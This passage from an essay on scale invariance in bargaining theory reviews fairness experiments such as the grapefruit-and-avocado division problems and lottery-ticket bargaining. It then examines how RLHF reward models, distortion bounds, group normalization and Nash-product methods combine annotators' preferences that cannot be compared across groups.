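| 4 | – | 82% | – |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 8 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 82% | 7% | 6% |
| 9 | 8% | – | – |
| 12 (Nash) | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Equal split of both fruits | 8% | 4% | 17% |

Jones loses 100 milligrams for each grapefruit moved to Smith, but Smith gains less each time his metabolism gets worse. For every milligram Smith gains, Jones loses 2 in the original version, 5 in the next and about 11 in the last. Most respondents chose equal intakes at 5 to 1. At 11 to 1, only 38 percent of 52 respondents did, though it was still the most popular choice.

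This doesn't mean they had accepted scale invariance. Only 6 percent went back to giving Jones 8 grapefruit. Many seem to have thought that helping Smith now required too great a sacrifice from Jones, a judgment that involves comparing Jones's loss with Smith's gain. The 27 percent who split the grapefruit equally and gave Smith the avocados are harder to interpret. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both prescribe this division if Smith is guaranteed the avocados even without an agreement, but people may also have chosen it as a simple compromise.

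### The same numbers as tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the same numbers but used them to measure willingness to pay. Jones will now buy any number of grapefruit at up to $1 a pound and detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two are in the same income-tax bracket, so it is less likely that Smith offers less because he is poorer. The problem is identical to the original when written as utility functions, but the answers were very different. Of 122 respondents, 35 percent gave Jones all 12 grapefruit, 24 percent gave him 9, and 28 percent gave him 8.

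When Smith's limit fell from 50 to 20 cents, only 6 percent of 102 new respondents chose the maximin division, which compensates him, down from 28 percent in the earlier group. Of the new respondents, 28 percent still gave Jones 8 grapefruit, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, and 47 percent gave him all 12.

We can use the published percentages to calculate how many grapefruit the average respondent gave Jones:

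| What the numbers measure | Smith at 50 | Smith at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin extracted (mg per fruit) | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Willingness to pay (cents per pound) | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The change of scale moved the average by more than three grapefruit when the numbers measured vitamins and hardly at all when they measured tastes. More people favoured each of the extreme divisions in the second taste question, but these shifts partly cancelled out in the average. Still, scale invariance describes the average answer about tastes quite well and the average answer about vitamins very badly.

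Respondents probably considered whether the change gave Smith a stronger claim. If his body extracts less of a vitamin he needs, he needs more fruit to be as healthy as before, but if he merely likes fruit less, he hasn't suffered a misfortune that Jones ought to make up for. Scale invariance is plausible when the size of a person's utility numbers doesn't affect what they are owed, but implausible when those numbers measure how far their needs are met. Philosophers who object to scale invariance on grounds of need rely on a similar distinction.

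Bar-Hillel's follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (1992), found that people give larger shares to those who extract less from a good when it meets a need, and to those who extract more when it gives pleasure. Giving more to people who get more pleasure is a utilitarian tendency and isn't scale-invariant. The taste questions can't show whether people favor the utilitarian solution or the Nash solution, because Jones always offers more for grapefruit than Smith does, so both solutions give Jones all 12. If Smith offered $2 a pound, the utilitarian solution would give Smith everything, while the Nash solution would still give Jones all the grapefruit. We would need answers to a question like this to know whether people ignore the scale of tastes.

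It would also be hard for an arbitrator to apply scale invariance to tastes and not to needs. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention a sculptor who works in very expensive materials, an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. We could call the materials a need, a taste or a condition of being productive. In most real disputes, a person's utility reflects a mixture of these, and an arbitrator can't tell the proportions from the utility numbers.

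Even when dividing goods that people need, respondents consider more than the amounts each person can get. In another version, Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit but can absorb it only with a second vitamin, found in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the numbers so that the possible pairs of benefits were exactly the same as in the original problem. This time 37 percent of 110 respondents chose benefits of 800 each, down from 82 percent, and 38 percent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, up from 2 percent. That second division gives Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith can't use, and gives each of them 6 avocados. It may have seemed fair because it equally splits the only fruit they both need. The result supports Roemer's objection to judging fairness from utilities alone.

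### Dividing money

Other researchers let people bargain for themselves. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) seated 30 pairs of male students face to face and gave each pair one task. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten had the same task, but one person could receive no more than 60 cents. They also split the dollar equally, as the Nash solution predicts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts 37.5 cents for the restricted person and 62.5 for the other.

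The remaining ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this is the original task with each person's utility scale changed, so a scale-invariant rule that splits the dollar equally must also split the chips equally, giving the two people 60 cents and 30 cents. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the person with the more valuable chips and 40 to the other, so each earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen concluded that people try to compare utilities whenever they can.

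Their test assumes that everyone's utility is proportional to money. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, designed an experiment that doesn't need this assumption. Two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning that person's own prize. Anyone who loses the lottery gets nothing, and so do both people if they can't agree. If we set each person's utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for the prize, someone with 40 tickets has a utility of 0.4, whatever the prize is and however that person feels about risk. Changing the size of a prize changes only the scale of that person's utility, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both predict 50 tickets each.

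The bargainers were anonymous and communicated through computer terminals. In some pairs, both people knew both prizes, while in others each knew only their own. The table shows how many more tickets the person with the smaller prize got on average. When the prizes were equal, it shows the average difference between the two people's tickets.

| Prizes | Both people know both prizes | Each person knows only their own prize |
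|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |

When bargainers knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally, as scale invariance requires. When they knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets and the other got 33. A 75 to 25 split would have equalised their expected winnings, so the typical agreement went about two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected winnings.

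The results for people who knew only their own prizes support part of the textbook view. Knowing that they had a lot to lose didn't by itself make people with a $3.75 prize settle for fewer tickets. The size of the prizes mattered once the bargainers could compare them. Nydegger (1977), in *Independent utility scaling and the nash bargaining model*, repeated the earlier experiment with separately constructed utility scales and reached a similar conclusion. Invariance seemed to hold when the procedure kept people from comparing their gains.

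### What bargainers compare

Bargainers who don't know how much money the other person would get may still compare something else, such as the number of chips each gets. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Malouf had pairs bargain over chips that were worth 1 cent each to some people and 3 cents each to others. When each person knew only the value of their own chips, the pairs divided the chips almost equally, whether or not the values differed.

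But the experiment also included a change of scale that both people could see. In some games, player 1 gained two chips for every chip player 2 gave up, so player 1 could have at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Compared with an ordinary division of 100 chips, this multiplies player 1's payoffs by 1.5 and player 2's by 0.75. Scale invariance therefore requires a division of 75 and 37.5 instead of 50 and 50. The pairs who couldn't see each other's money stayed close to equal numbers of chips, with average gaps of 2 to 7 chips. Apparently they had been trying to equalise chips in the earlier games too, which gave the scale-invariant answer because only the hidden cash values changed.

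People don't equalise every number they see, though. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe an experiment from the previous year in which people bargained over lottery tickets for prizes stated in chips. Some knew how many chips the other person could win but not what those chips were worth. Knowing the number of chips had no significant effect, and they still divided the tickets about equally. When they also knew the cash values, agreements shifted towards equal expected money, as before. Both people seem to recognise money as a standard, but not the number of chips in someone's prize.

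More recent experiments confirm that visible changes of scale affect agreements. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, asked 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo to imagine owning chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and participants earned real money for the eggs. When each hen laid one egg for either owner, nearly all pairs took 75 hens each. When hens laid two eggs for one owner and one for the other, the usual agreement gave the more productive owner 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same amount. A scale-invariant rule that treats the owners alike would have kept the division at 75 each.

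Some participants accepted less than they would have received without an agreement. In one version, the more productive owner would earn 180 units of money without an agreement and the other would earn 30, while an equal split gave them 100 each. Fewer than half of the agreements left both people at least as well off as no agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions never leave a party below its disagreement utility, so scale invariance is not why they fail to predict the rest. Navarro and Veszteg found that both solutions predicted agreements poorly overall. On average, the best predictor was a rule that splits the money equally unless this would leave someone worse off than no agreement, in which case that person gets exactly their disagreement payoff.

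In a later experiment, reported in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) tested the two parts of the invariance axiom separately. Changing the zero of a person's scale generally had little effect on agreements, but changing the unit affected them. Invariance held when people knew only their own circumstances. Huang likewise reports in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* that concerns about fairness affect transactions less when the parties know less about each other.

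Equal money isn't the only standard that bargainers use. In *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015) found that many pairs turned down an equal and efficient contract for an unequal one with larger total earnings. This limits how far we can generalise from Nydegger and Owen's ten identical agreements, but it doesn't support scale invariance, because maximising the total also requires adding one person's money to another's, as a utilitarian adds utilities.

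### From what people do to what is fair

Bargainers may appeal to a standard of fairness because it helps them. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one person in each pair a possible prize of $20 and the other a possible prize of $5, then varied who knew both amounts. Agreements depended mainly on whether the person with the $5 prize knew. If people with the larger prize had been trying to equalise expected winnings for the sake of fairness, their own knowledge should have mattered more. It seems that the person with the smaller prize has to know about the inequality and demand compensation for it.

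Roth and Schoumaker explain such results by what bargainers expect from each other. They imagine a man who has bargained many times with people secretly told to let him have 80 percent of the money. The next person, who knows this record, would take a big risk by demanding more than 20 percent. In their own experiment, bargainers with different expectations did obtain different payoffs. The imagined case resembles Schelling's point about the 80–20 split, and it would be odd to infer that 80 percent had become the man's fair share. Laboratory agreements can refute the claim that the Nash solution predicts how people bargain, but an arbitrator still needs a reason to think the agreements people reach are fair.

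The fruit questions are better evidence about fairness because the respondents had nothing to gain. Yaari and Bar-Hillel treat such judgments as evidence in a search for what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we propose principles, check them against our judgments about cases and revise whichever seems less secure. A defender of scale invariance could therefore reject the majority's answer, but would need to argue that the axiom is more credible than the judgment that Smith should get more fruit.

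There are some reasons to be cautious about these answers. The question came at the end of a university entrance examination, and respondents had five minutes to choose from a list that stated how much vitamin each person would get. This may have encouraged them to look for equal numbers. Each respondent also saw only one version, so nobody had to explain why Smith's share should change when his metabolism did. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from lecture audiences and professional economists.

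Another of their questions gives more reason to worry that people equalise numbers without asking what the numbers mean. Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none. Smith believes that each contains 50. Nobody knows the truth, and nothing suggests that their bodies differ. If Jones gets 8 grapefruit and Smith gets the rest, each believes that he himself is getting 800 milligrams, but at least one of them is wrong. Of 145 respondents, 51 percent chose this division, while 34 percent split both fruits equally. Most of a group of 44 economists and graduate students, who are trained to distrust interpersonal comparisons, also chose it, although they had several weeks to think. They explained that it gave the largest equal amounts of vitamin, so they were equating two numbers that came from incompatible beliefs.

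Defenders of scale invariance can also reply that vitamins and money are comparable in a way that utility may not be. We can measure Jones's 800 milligrams and Smith's 320 on the same scale. The experiments show that people want to use comparisons of milligrams and dollars when they have them, which is compatible with Robbins's doubts about comparing people's satisfaction.

The reply is correct, but it makes scale invariance harder to defend as a complete account of fairness. Suppose group A's numbers for P, Q and R in the running example fall from 0, 6 and 9 to 0, 0.6 and 0.9. If somebody has only changed A's unit, the arbitrator has no reason to change the policy. But suppose the numbers are the hours of work that the assistant saves each member per week, and both groups want as many hours as possible and are neutral about risk. Then A has lost nine tenths of the benefit of every policy.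 A's preferences among lotteries are the same in both cases, so neither solution changes its choice. The respondents who gave Smith more fruit when his metabolism got worse would presumably care which had happened.

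## Do the preference data used to train AI contain comparable units?

Respondents could use milligrams and dollars as a common scale for comparing people. Developers who train an AI assistant on human judgments usually have no such scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show human annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The scores look like utilities, but their unit isn't arbitrary in the way the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is.

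### How rewards get their unit

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates the rewards r of two answers to the chance that someone prefers one of them:

chance of choosing R over Q = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(R) − r(Q)])

Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two answers, we can simply solve the formula for the difference:

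r(R) − r(Q) = ln(share choosing R / share choosing Q)

The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every reward leaves the difference unchanged. But changing the unit changes the formula's predictions. If a group chooses R 90 percent of the time and we double its rewards, the formula predicts about 99 percent, which no longer matches the group's choices.

Suppose annotators from groups A and B compare answers written under policies R and Q. Group A's annotators choose the R answer 90 percent of the time, and group B's choose the Q answer 60 percent of the time.

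| Data | Share choosing R | Fitted r(R) − r(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A alone | 90% | 2.20 |
| Group B alone | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both groups pooled, in equal numbers | 65% | 0.62 |

If we add the two separately fitted rewards, R wins by 1.79, and A's preference counts about 5.4 times as heavily as B's. That ratio comes entirely from how consistently each group's annotators choose, not from anyone's decision about how to weight the groups.

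A may be more consistent because its members care more, or because the question is clearer to them. An annotator can spot the answer with fewer spelling mistakes every time and hardly care about spelling. B's annotators may be paying less attention. If they click at random on half the questions and choose Q 70 percent of the time on the rest, they choose Q 60 percent of the time overall. With full attention, their fitted difference would roughly double, to 0.85. A's figure of 2.20 may instead measure agreement within the group. If nine tenths of A's members always choose R and the others always choose Q, we can't infer from it how strongly any of them feels. We can't tell from the shares alone which explanation is right.

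The groups' choices among gambles lead to a very different result. In a move from Q to R, A gains 3 of a possible 9 and B loses 8 of a possible 10, so B has more at stake relative to its own range. The two measurements don't contradict each other, because choices among gambles measure willingness to take risks, while the other measurement is of how reliably people pick the same answer.

### One reward model for everyone

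Developers often fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. This averages the groups' choice frequencies before converting them into a reward, whereas fitting separate models converts each group's frequencies first and then adds the rewards. Both methods favour R in the table, but they can disagree when the groups differ in size. If A supplied 18 percent of the annotators, R would win 49 percent of the pooled choices, so the pooled model would favour Q. Adding the separate rewards, weighted by group size, would still favour R.

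Pooling limits how much a consistent minority can count, because nobody can choose R more than 100 percent of the time. If A supplied less than a sixth of the annotators, the pooled model would favour Q even if they always chose R. Fitting a separate reward for each group removes this limit. If A's annotators chose R 99.9 percent of the time, their fitted difference would be 6.9, and they could outweigh B with only 6 percent of the annotators.

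With more than two answers, pooling amounts to a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an ideal pooled model ranks answers by Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

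This favours widely acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. It also makes the result depend on which alternatives the annotators saw. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a similar weakness, because withdrawing a policy that nobody expected to adopt can change its outcome.

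Many developers also replace the frequencies with a majority vote before fitting the model, treating disagreement as noise. A 65 percent win and a 95 percent win are then recorded identically, so the data no longer contain even the unit of consistency. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

### How much can a minority lose?

In an early example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a few low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US government grants for students who need financial help, while everyone else slightly prefers an answer that doesn't mention the grants. Training on everyone's pooled preferences gives too little weight to the students' stronger preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of loss "minority erasure".

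*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the loss can be. It assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

The argument uses a population with an intense minority. For example, let β be 5 and suppose that 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority chooses the special answer over any other 99 percent of the time, and the majority rejects it 62 percent of the time. When the two groups' choices are pooled, every comparison between answers splits about 50–50. The special answer gives an average utility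 of 0.20 and the others give 0.08, but someone who sees only one choice from each user cannot identify the special answer.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For a pooled reward model with no other constraints, Gölz and colleagues could only prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number, about 6.4. Developers usually also require the trained assistant to stay close to the original model, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β.

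An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mix. The method is named after Nash's equilibrium theory in games and is unrelated to his bargaining solution. In the example with 65 percent of pooled choices for R, Nash learning selects R, whereas the Nash bargaining solution selects Q.

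Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply to the exponential result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" and study what happens when developers clip extreme rewards. They also judge RLHF by average utility, so their defence doesn't avoid the problem of comparing utility between users.

These calculations assume that β is the same for everyone, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state explicitly in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Without that assumption, the example can be reversed. Suppose the minority values the special answer at only 0.1 but has a β of 50, because its members are very careful annotators. They would still choose it 99 percent of the time, and every comparison would still come out at 50–50. But the special answer would give an average utility of 0.02, a quarter of what the others give. Whether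 the minority has suffered a serious loss depends on a comparison between people that the choices can't settle.

Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that can give different answers to different groups, including overlapping ones, and guarantees each group a result close to the best that the data allow. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. Their method's distortion averaged 1.08 in the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Distortion measures each group against its own best result, so multiplying all of one group's ratings by ten wouldn't affect it. But averaging ratings within a group still treats one person's point as equal to another's.

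Collecting more than one choice per person can remove some of the ambiguity. With only one choice each, a population in which everyone is indifferent can look the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two choices per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions. Such data would show whether A's 90 percent reflects agreement among its members or the consistency of each one, but not whether a consistent member cares more or is just paying more attention.

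Response times might help make annotators' preferences comparable, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover an average preference from the choices and response times of anonymous annotators. The method models a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary, and it assumes that all annotators have the same boundary. A cautious annotator who waits for more evidence than the others would violate this assumption. Response times therefore support comparisons between people only if we already assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide.

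### Edgeworth's just-noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for comparing pleasure between people: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change a person can detect with a fixed probability, typically 75 percent.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 75 percent chance corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. A's preference for R over Q therefore equals exactly two just-noticeable differences, and B's preference for Q equals a little over a third of one. If we accept the formula, adding separately fitted rewards is equivalent to Edgeworth's proposal.

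Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, gave the proposal a formal basis. They start from an example by Duncan Luce. Someone can't taste the difference between a cup of coffee with no sugar and one with a single grain, or between one grain and two, but can certainly taste the difference between no sugar and a spoonful. To represent such preferences, we need a utility function u and a threshold δ:

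the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ

Multiplying u by 10 also multiplies the threshold δ by 10, so the number of thresholds between two options stays almost the same whatever scale we use. This gives us a unit that we can apply to different people and find from their choices without asking about lotteries.

Under the main axiom, society should prefer a change that affects only one person's goods exactly when that person prefers it. A gain of one threshold for anyone therefore takes society exactly to the edge of its own threshold. All thresholds must then count equally, so social welfare is the sum of each person's utility divided by that person's δ, at least for outcomes that are whole numbers of thresholds apart.

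The axiom assumes that we can change one person's goods without changing anyone else's. That makes sense for money or parking spaces, but A and B must live under the same policy, so no choice between P, Q and R affects only one of them. An arbitrator could still adopt Edgeworth's unit, but would need a further reason to.

Argenziano and Gilboa think the unit captures common moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the office, while another driver may not. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), says that just-noticeable differences make comparisons meaningful but do not show that we ought to rely on them.

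One objection is that sensitivity isn't the same as need. If a connoisseur and a novice share a fine wine and an ordinary one, Edgeworth's rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who can taste more differences between the two. That seems unfair if the connoisseur learned to taste those differences by being rich enough to drink good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn too, so a calculation that covers future years might favour giving the novice some of the fine wine now. This reply covers only people whose sensitivity will increase. An annotator who finds two answers hard to tell apart because they are in her second language might still be the person a bad answer harms most.

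Annotators can also exaggerate their sensitivity. The 2016 version argues that people can't easily exploit the rule, because nobody can detect differences they don't perceive, and pretending to be less sensitive only lowers their weight. This is plausible when people compare weights or tastes, but an annotator who mildly prefers R can choose it every time, and the fitted rewards will then treat her as highly sensitive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise warns that contributors who understand how a system combines their choices can influence the outcome by how they label.

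### Normalizing rewards for each group

Developers who don't want consistent or easily pleased groups to dominate can put each group's rewards on a standard scale. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Apple that does this by modifying a widely used training algorithm. In the original algorithm, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

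The modified method keeps a running record of all the rewards from each group of users with similar preferences, and uses the record in place of the current batch of answers:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a majority group has an average reward of about 0.8 and a minority group has an average of about 0.3. A reward of 0.5 would then be good for the minority and poor for the majority. They argue that looking only at the current batch hides such differences and leads the assistant to favour common preferences.

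Multiplying all of one group's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the group's standardized scores. The method is therefore scale-invariant, but it treats one standard deviation as equally important for every group. Using each group's average as zero is also questionable. If a group's average is low because the assistant has always served it badly, new answers are judged against that poor service.

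The method is meant for assistants that give different groups different answers, but the same normalization can change which shared policy we choose. Suppose the fitted rewards of A and B are spaced like the utilities we found from gambles. A's rewards for P, Q and R are then 0, 4.39 and 6.59, and B's are 0.51, 0.41 and 0.

| Policy | Sum of fitted rewards | Sum after normalizing each group |
|---|---|---|
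| P | 0.51 | −0.41 |
| Q | 4.80 | 0.73 |
| R | 6.59 | −0.32 |

The unnormalized sum selects R because A's rewards cover a range 13 times as wide as B's. Normalizing gives both groups the same variance, which changes the choice to Q. The zero–one rule would also select Q, but the two methods can select different policies when the list of policies changes.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to pick the next film a user would watch from four candidates. The model was right 65.77 percent of the time with their method and 63.79 percent with the standard algorithm. The gain shows that the normalization can help a model learn what different users like. But the reward was mainly for a correct prediction, so the result has little bearing on whether the normalized rewards measure equal benefits.

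The result of normalizing also depends on how people are grouped. For the films, the researchers used an algorithm to cluster similar user profiles. For a set of book reviews without user profiles, they grouped the reviews by rating. Grouping by rating may be reasonable for training a model to write reviews, but people who gave a book two stars are not a party with a shared claim.

### What a scale-invariant solution would discard and still need

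*Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats it as crucial that a method for combining several people's preferences give the same result when the zero or unit of any person's rewards changes, and criticises welfare functions that lack this property. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would have it if applied to the fitted rewards, so they would ignore that A's preference between R and Q is 5.4 times as consistent as B's. This is an advantage if the difference comes from annotators' attention or exaggeration, but a loss if it comes from how much each group cares.

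Both solutions would still use the relative spacing of each group's rewards, but they need the spacing found from choices between gambles. Suppose that A's annotators choose R over having no assistant 95 percent of the time, which gives a fitted reward difference of 2.94. Since R is 2.20 above Q, Q is only a quarter of the way from no assistant to R. When we offered A gambles, Q was two thirds of the way. If an arbitrator used the fitted spacing for A and kept B's utilities as they were, the Nash solution would change from Q for certain to Q with probability 67 percent and R with probability 33 percent, even though A's attitudes to gambles had not changed.

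Preference data seldom compare an assistant's answer with having no assistant. Annotators normally choose between two answers, so the rewards have no natural zero from which to measure gains, and someone has to decide which outcome counts as no agreement.

The lack of data on lotteries is also a problem for the utilitarian alternative. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities with a theorem about preferences over lotteries, but acknowledges in a footnote that its own utilities concern definite outcomes. An assistant trained by Nash learning may choose its answers at random, but this doesn't supply the missing data, because its annotators compare only individual answers, not lotteries over them.

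Developers could collect the missing information by offering each group gambles like those used to derive the utilities in the running example. Each group would evaluate only its own prospects, so the answers would provide what the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions need without establishing a common unit of utility.

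## What must be decided before these solutions can settle an AI's behaviour?

Suppose a developer has offered both groups these gambles and knows exactly how each ranks the policies and the lotteries over them. The developer still can't calculate either solution without deciding three things that scale invariance doesn't determine: what happens if the groups fail to agree, which policies they may choose from, and which groups take part.

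Developers currently decide how their models behave and publish the result, without bargaining with groups of users. In its Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, OpenAI asks its models to serve what people value within firm boundaries that the company sets. A model can often do this by answering different users differently, so groups would need to bargain mainly over what they must share, such as the boundaries. Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply bargaining solutions to shared models.

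### Bargaining over a shared predictor

The most direct use of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution comes from Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They consider a single predictor that has to serve several groups. The fallback is a crude baseline, such as guessing the average for everyone, and a group's best case is the most accurate predictor for that group alone. They then make the smallest of the following shares as large as possible:

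share = (baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

One of their tests involves predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. Knowing age could reduce the prediction error for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. The table compares their method with the equal-loss solution, which minimises the largest shortfall of any group from its best case. The last column sets the largest possible reductions in error at 1 and 10.

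| Rule | Share for white workers | Share for non-white workers | Reductions in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57% | 57% | 0.57 and 5.7 |
| Equal loss | −74% | 82% | −0.74 and 8.2 |

The equal-loss solution gives white workers worse predictions than the baseline does. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can't do this to any group as long as the baseline is one of the available predictors.

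Both groups' errors are on the same scale here, so we don't have to ignore their size. Han and colleagues ignore it because they doubt that an equal reduction in error matters as much to every group. Someone who disagreed could point out that the equal-loss solution removes more total error if the two groups count equally. Prediction error is also a poor substitute for welfare, since a worker whose income a lender overestimates may prefer the lender's model to stay wrong.

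Han and colleagues argue that under their rule, using a richer class of models can't harm any group. But individual monotonicity guarantees this only if the other groups' best cases stay the same. As we saw, B gets less when R joins P and Q, because R raises the most that A could get. Han and colleagues advise practitioners to decide first which axioms matter to them, and do not claim that their rule suits every case.

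Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, use the Nash solution to share the burden of experimenting. When doctors search for the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, some patients get a worse dose so that others can benefit from what the doctors learn. A group's fallback is the result it would get if the system learned only from its own members. Its gain is how much less it loses through poor doses than it would under that fallback. Baek and Farias prove that minimising the total loss can make one group do all the experimenting while another benefits without doing any. In a case study using real warfarin data, the Nash solution balanced the gains across racial and age groups, with a small increase in the total loss.

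This fallback is unusually easy to defend because each group could in principle have its own trial, and all of them can gain by sharing data.

### Products without a fallback

Methods for language models often multiply rewards instead of gains. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each party's comparisons and look for the single policy with the largest product of rewards. To guard against errors in the fitted rewards, they score each policy by the lowest product still plausible given the data.

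Comparisons between answers don't determine a zero point for the rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's rewards to keep them positive. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies.

We can see this with the fitted rewards from the previous section, which were 0, 4.39 and 6.59 for A and 0.51, 0.41 and 0 for B:

| Constant added to both groups' rewards | Product for P | Product for Q | Product for R | Choice |
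|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | Q |
| 2 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 17.2 | R |

Adding a constant c to both rewards increases their product by c times their sum, plus c². The c² term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If c is large enough, the product ranks policies almost as the sum does, and A wins again because its annotators are more consistent.

*Policy Aggregation* lists methods based on the Nash product among those whose results depend on the zero and unit of the rewards, even though the Nash solution is scale-invariant. The Nash solution has this property because it subtracts each party's fallback before multiplying, and a method that skips the subtraction loses it.

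Zhong and colleagues prove that their method's loss shrinks as each party supplies more comparisons, but they do not test it on real users. They also assume that the parties answer honestly, but cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods of this kind can reward parties for misreporting their preferences.

*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that uses 75 simulated social groups to train a personalized model, and aims to make the model equally accurate for everyone. The training objective adds the logarithm of each group's reward to the reward itself, which favours groups with low rewards. It has a tiny constant, included for numerical stability, where a bargaining solution would have a fallback. The rewards for correct answers and a suitable style use the same units for every group.

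On StereoSet, a test of social bias, accuracy for the worst-served group was 77.3 percent with the logarithmic term and 61.3 percent without it. The gap between that group and the average was 1.5 points with the term and 9.5 without it. This is good evidence that the term protects the worst-served group. But every group wants correct answers, and we can compare accuracy directly, so the experiment doesn't test how to settle a conflict between groups whose benefits we can't compare. The objective also isn't scale-invariant, because multiplying one group's rewards by ten makes them count ten times as much in the unlogged part.

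Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, come closer to a scale-invariant bargain. To write a statement on behalf of people who disagree, they represent each person with a language model and define a statement's utility to that person as the probability that the model would write it. They then choose the lottery over statements with the largest product of expected utilities. Multiplying one person's probabilities by a constant would not change which lottery they choose.

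The implicit fallback is a statement that the person's model would never generate. Nobody asks the participants whether that would be as bad for them as having no statement. The method does protect coalitions in a different way, since none could do better by taking its proportional share of the lottery's probability and allocating it as its members wish. Blair and Larson checked this in a small simulation with four steps and three possible words at each step. Their lottery passed, while a uniform lottery and the statement with the largest total utility both failed.

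When a single statement is needed, the method switches to an egalitarian rule, which picks the statement whose lowest log-probability across people's models is highest. This rule requires log-probabilities to be in units that are comparable between people. Someone whose model spreads its probability over many phrasings will seem worse off than someone whose model concentrates it on a few, even if both are equally happy with the statement.

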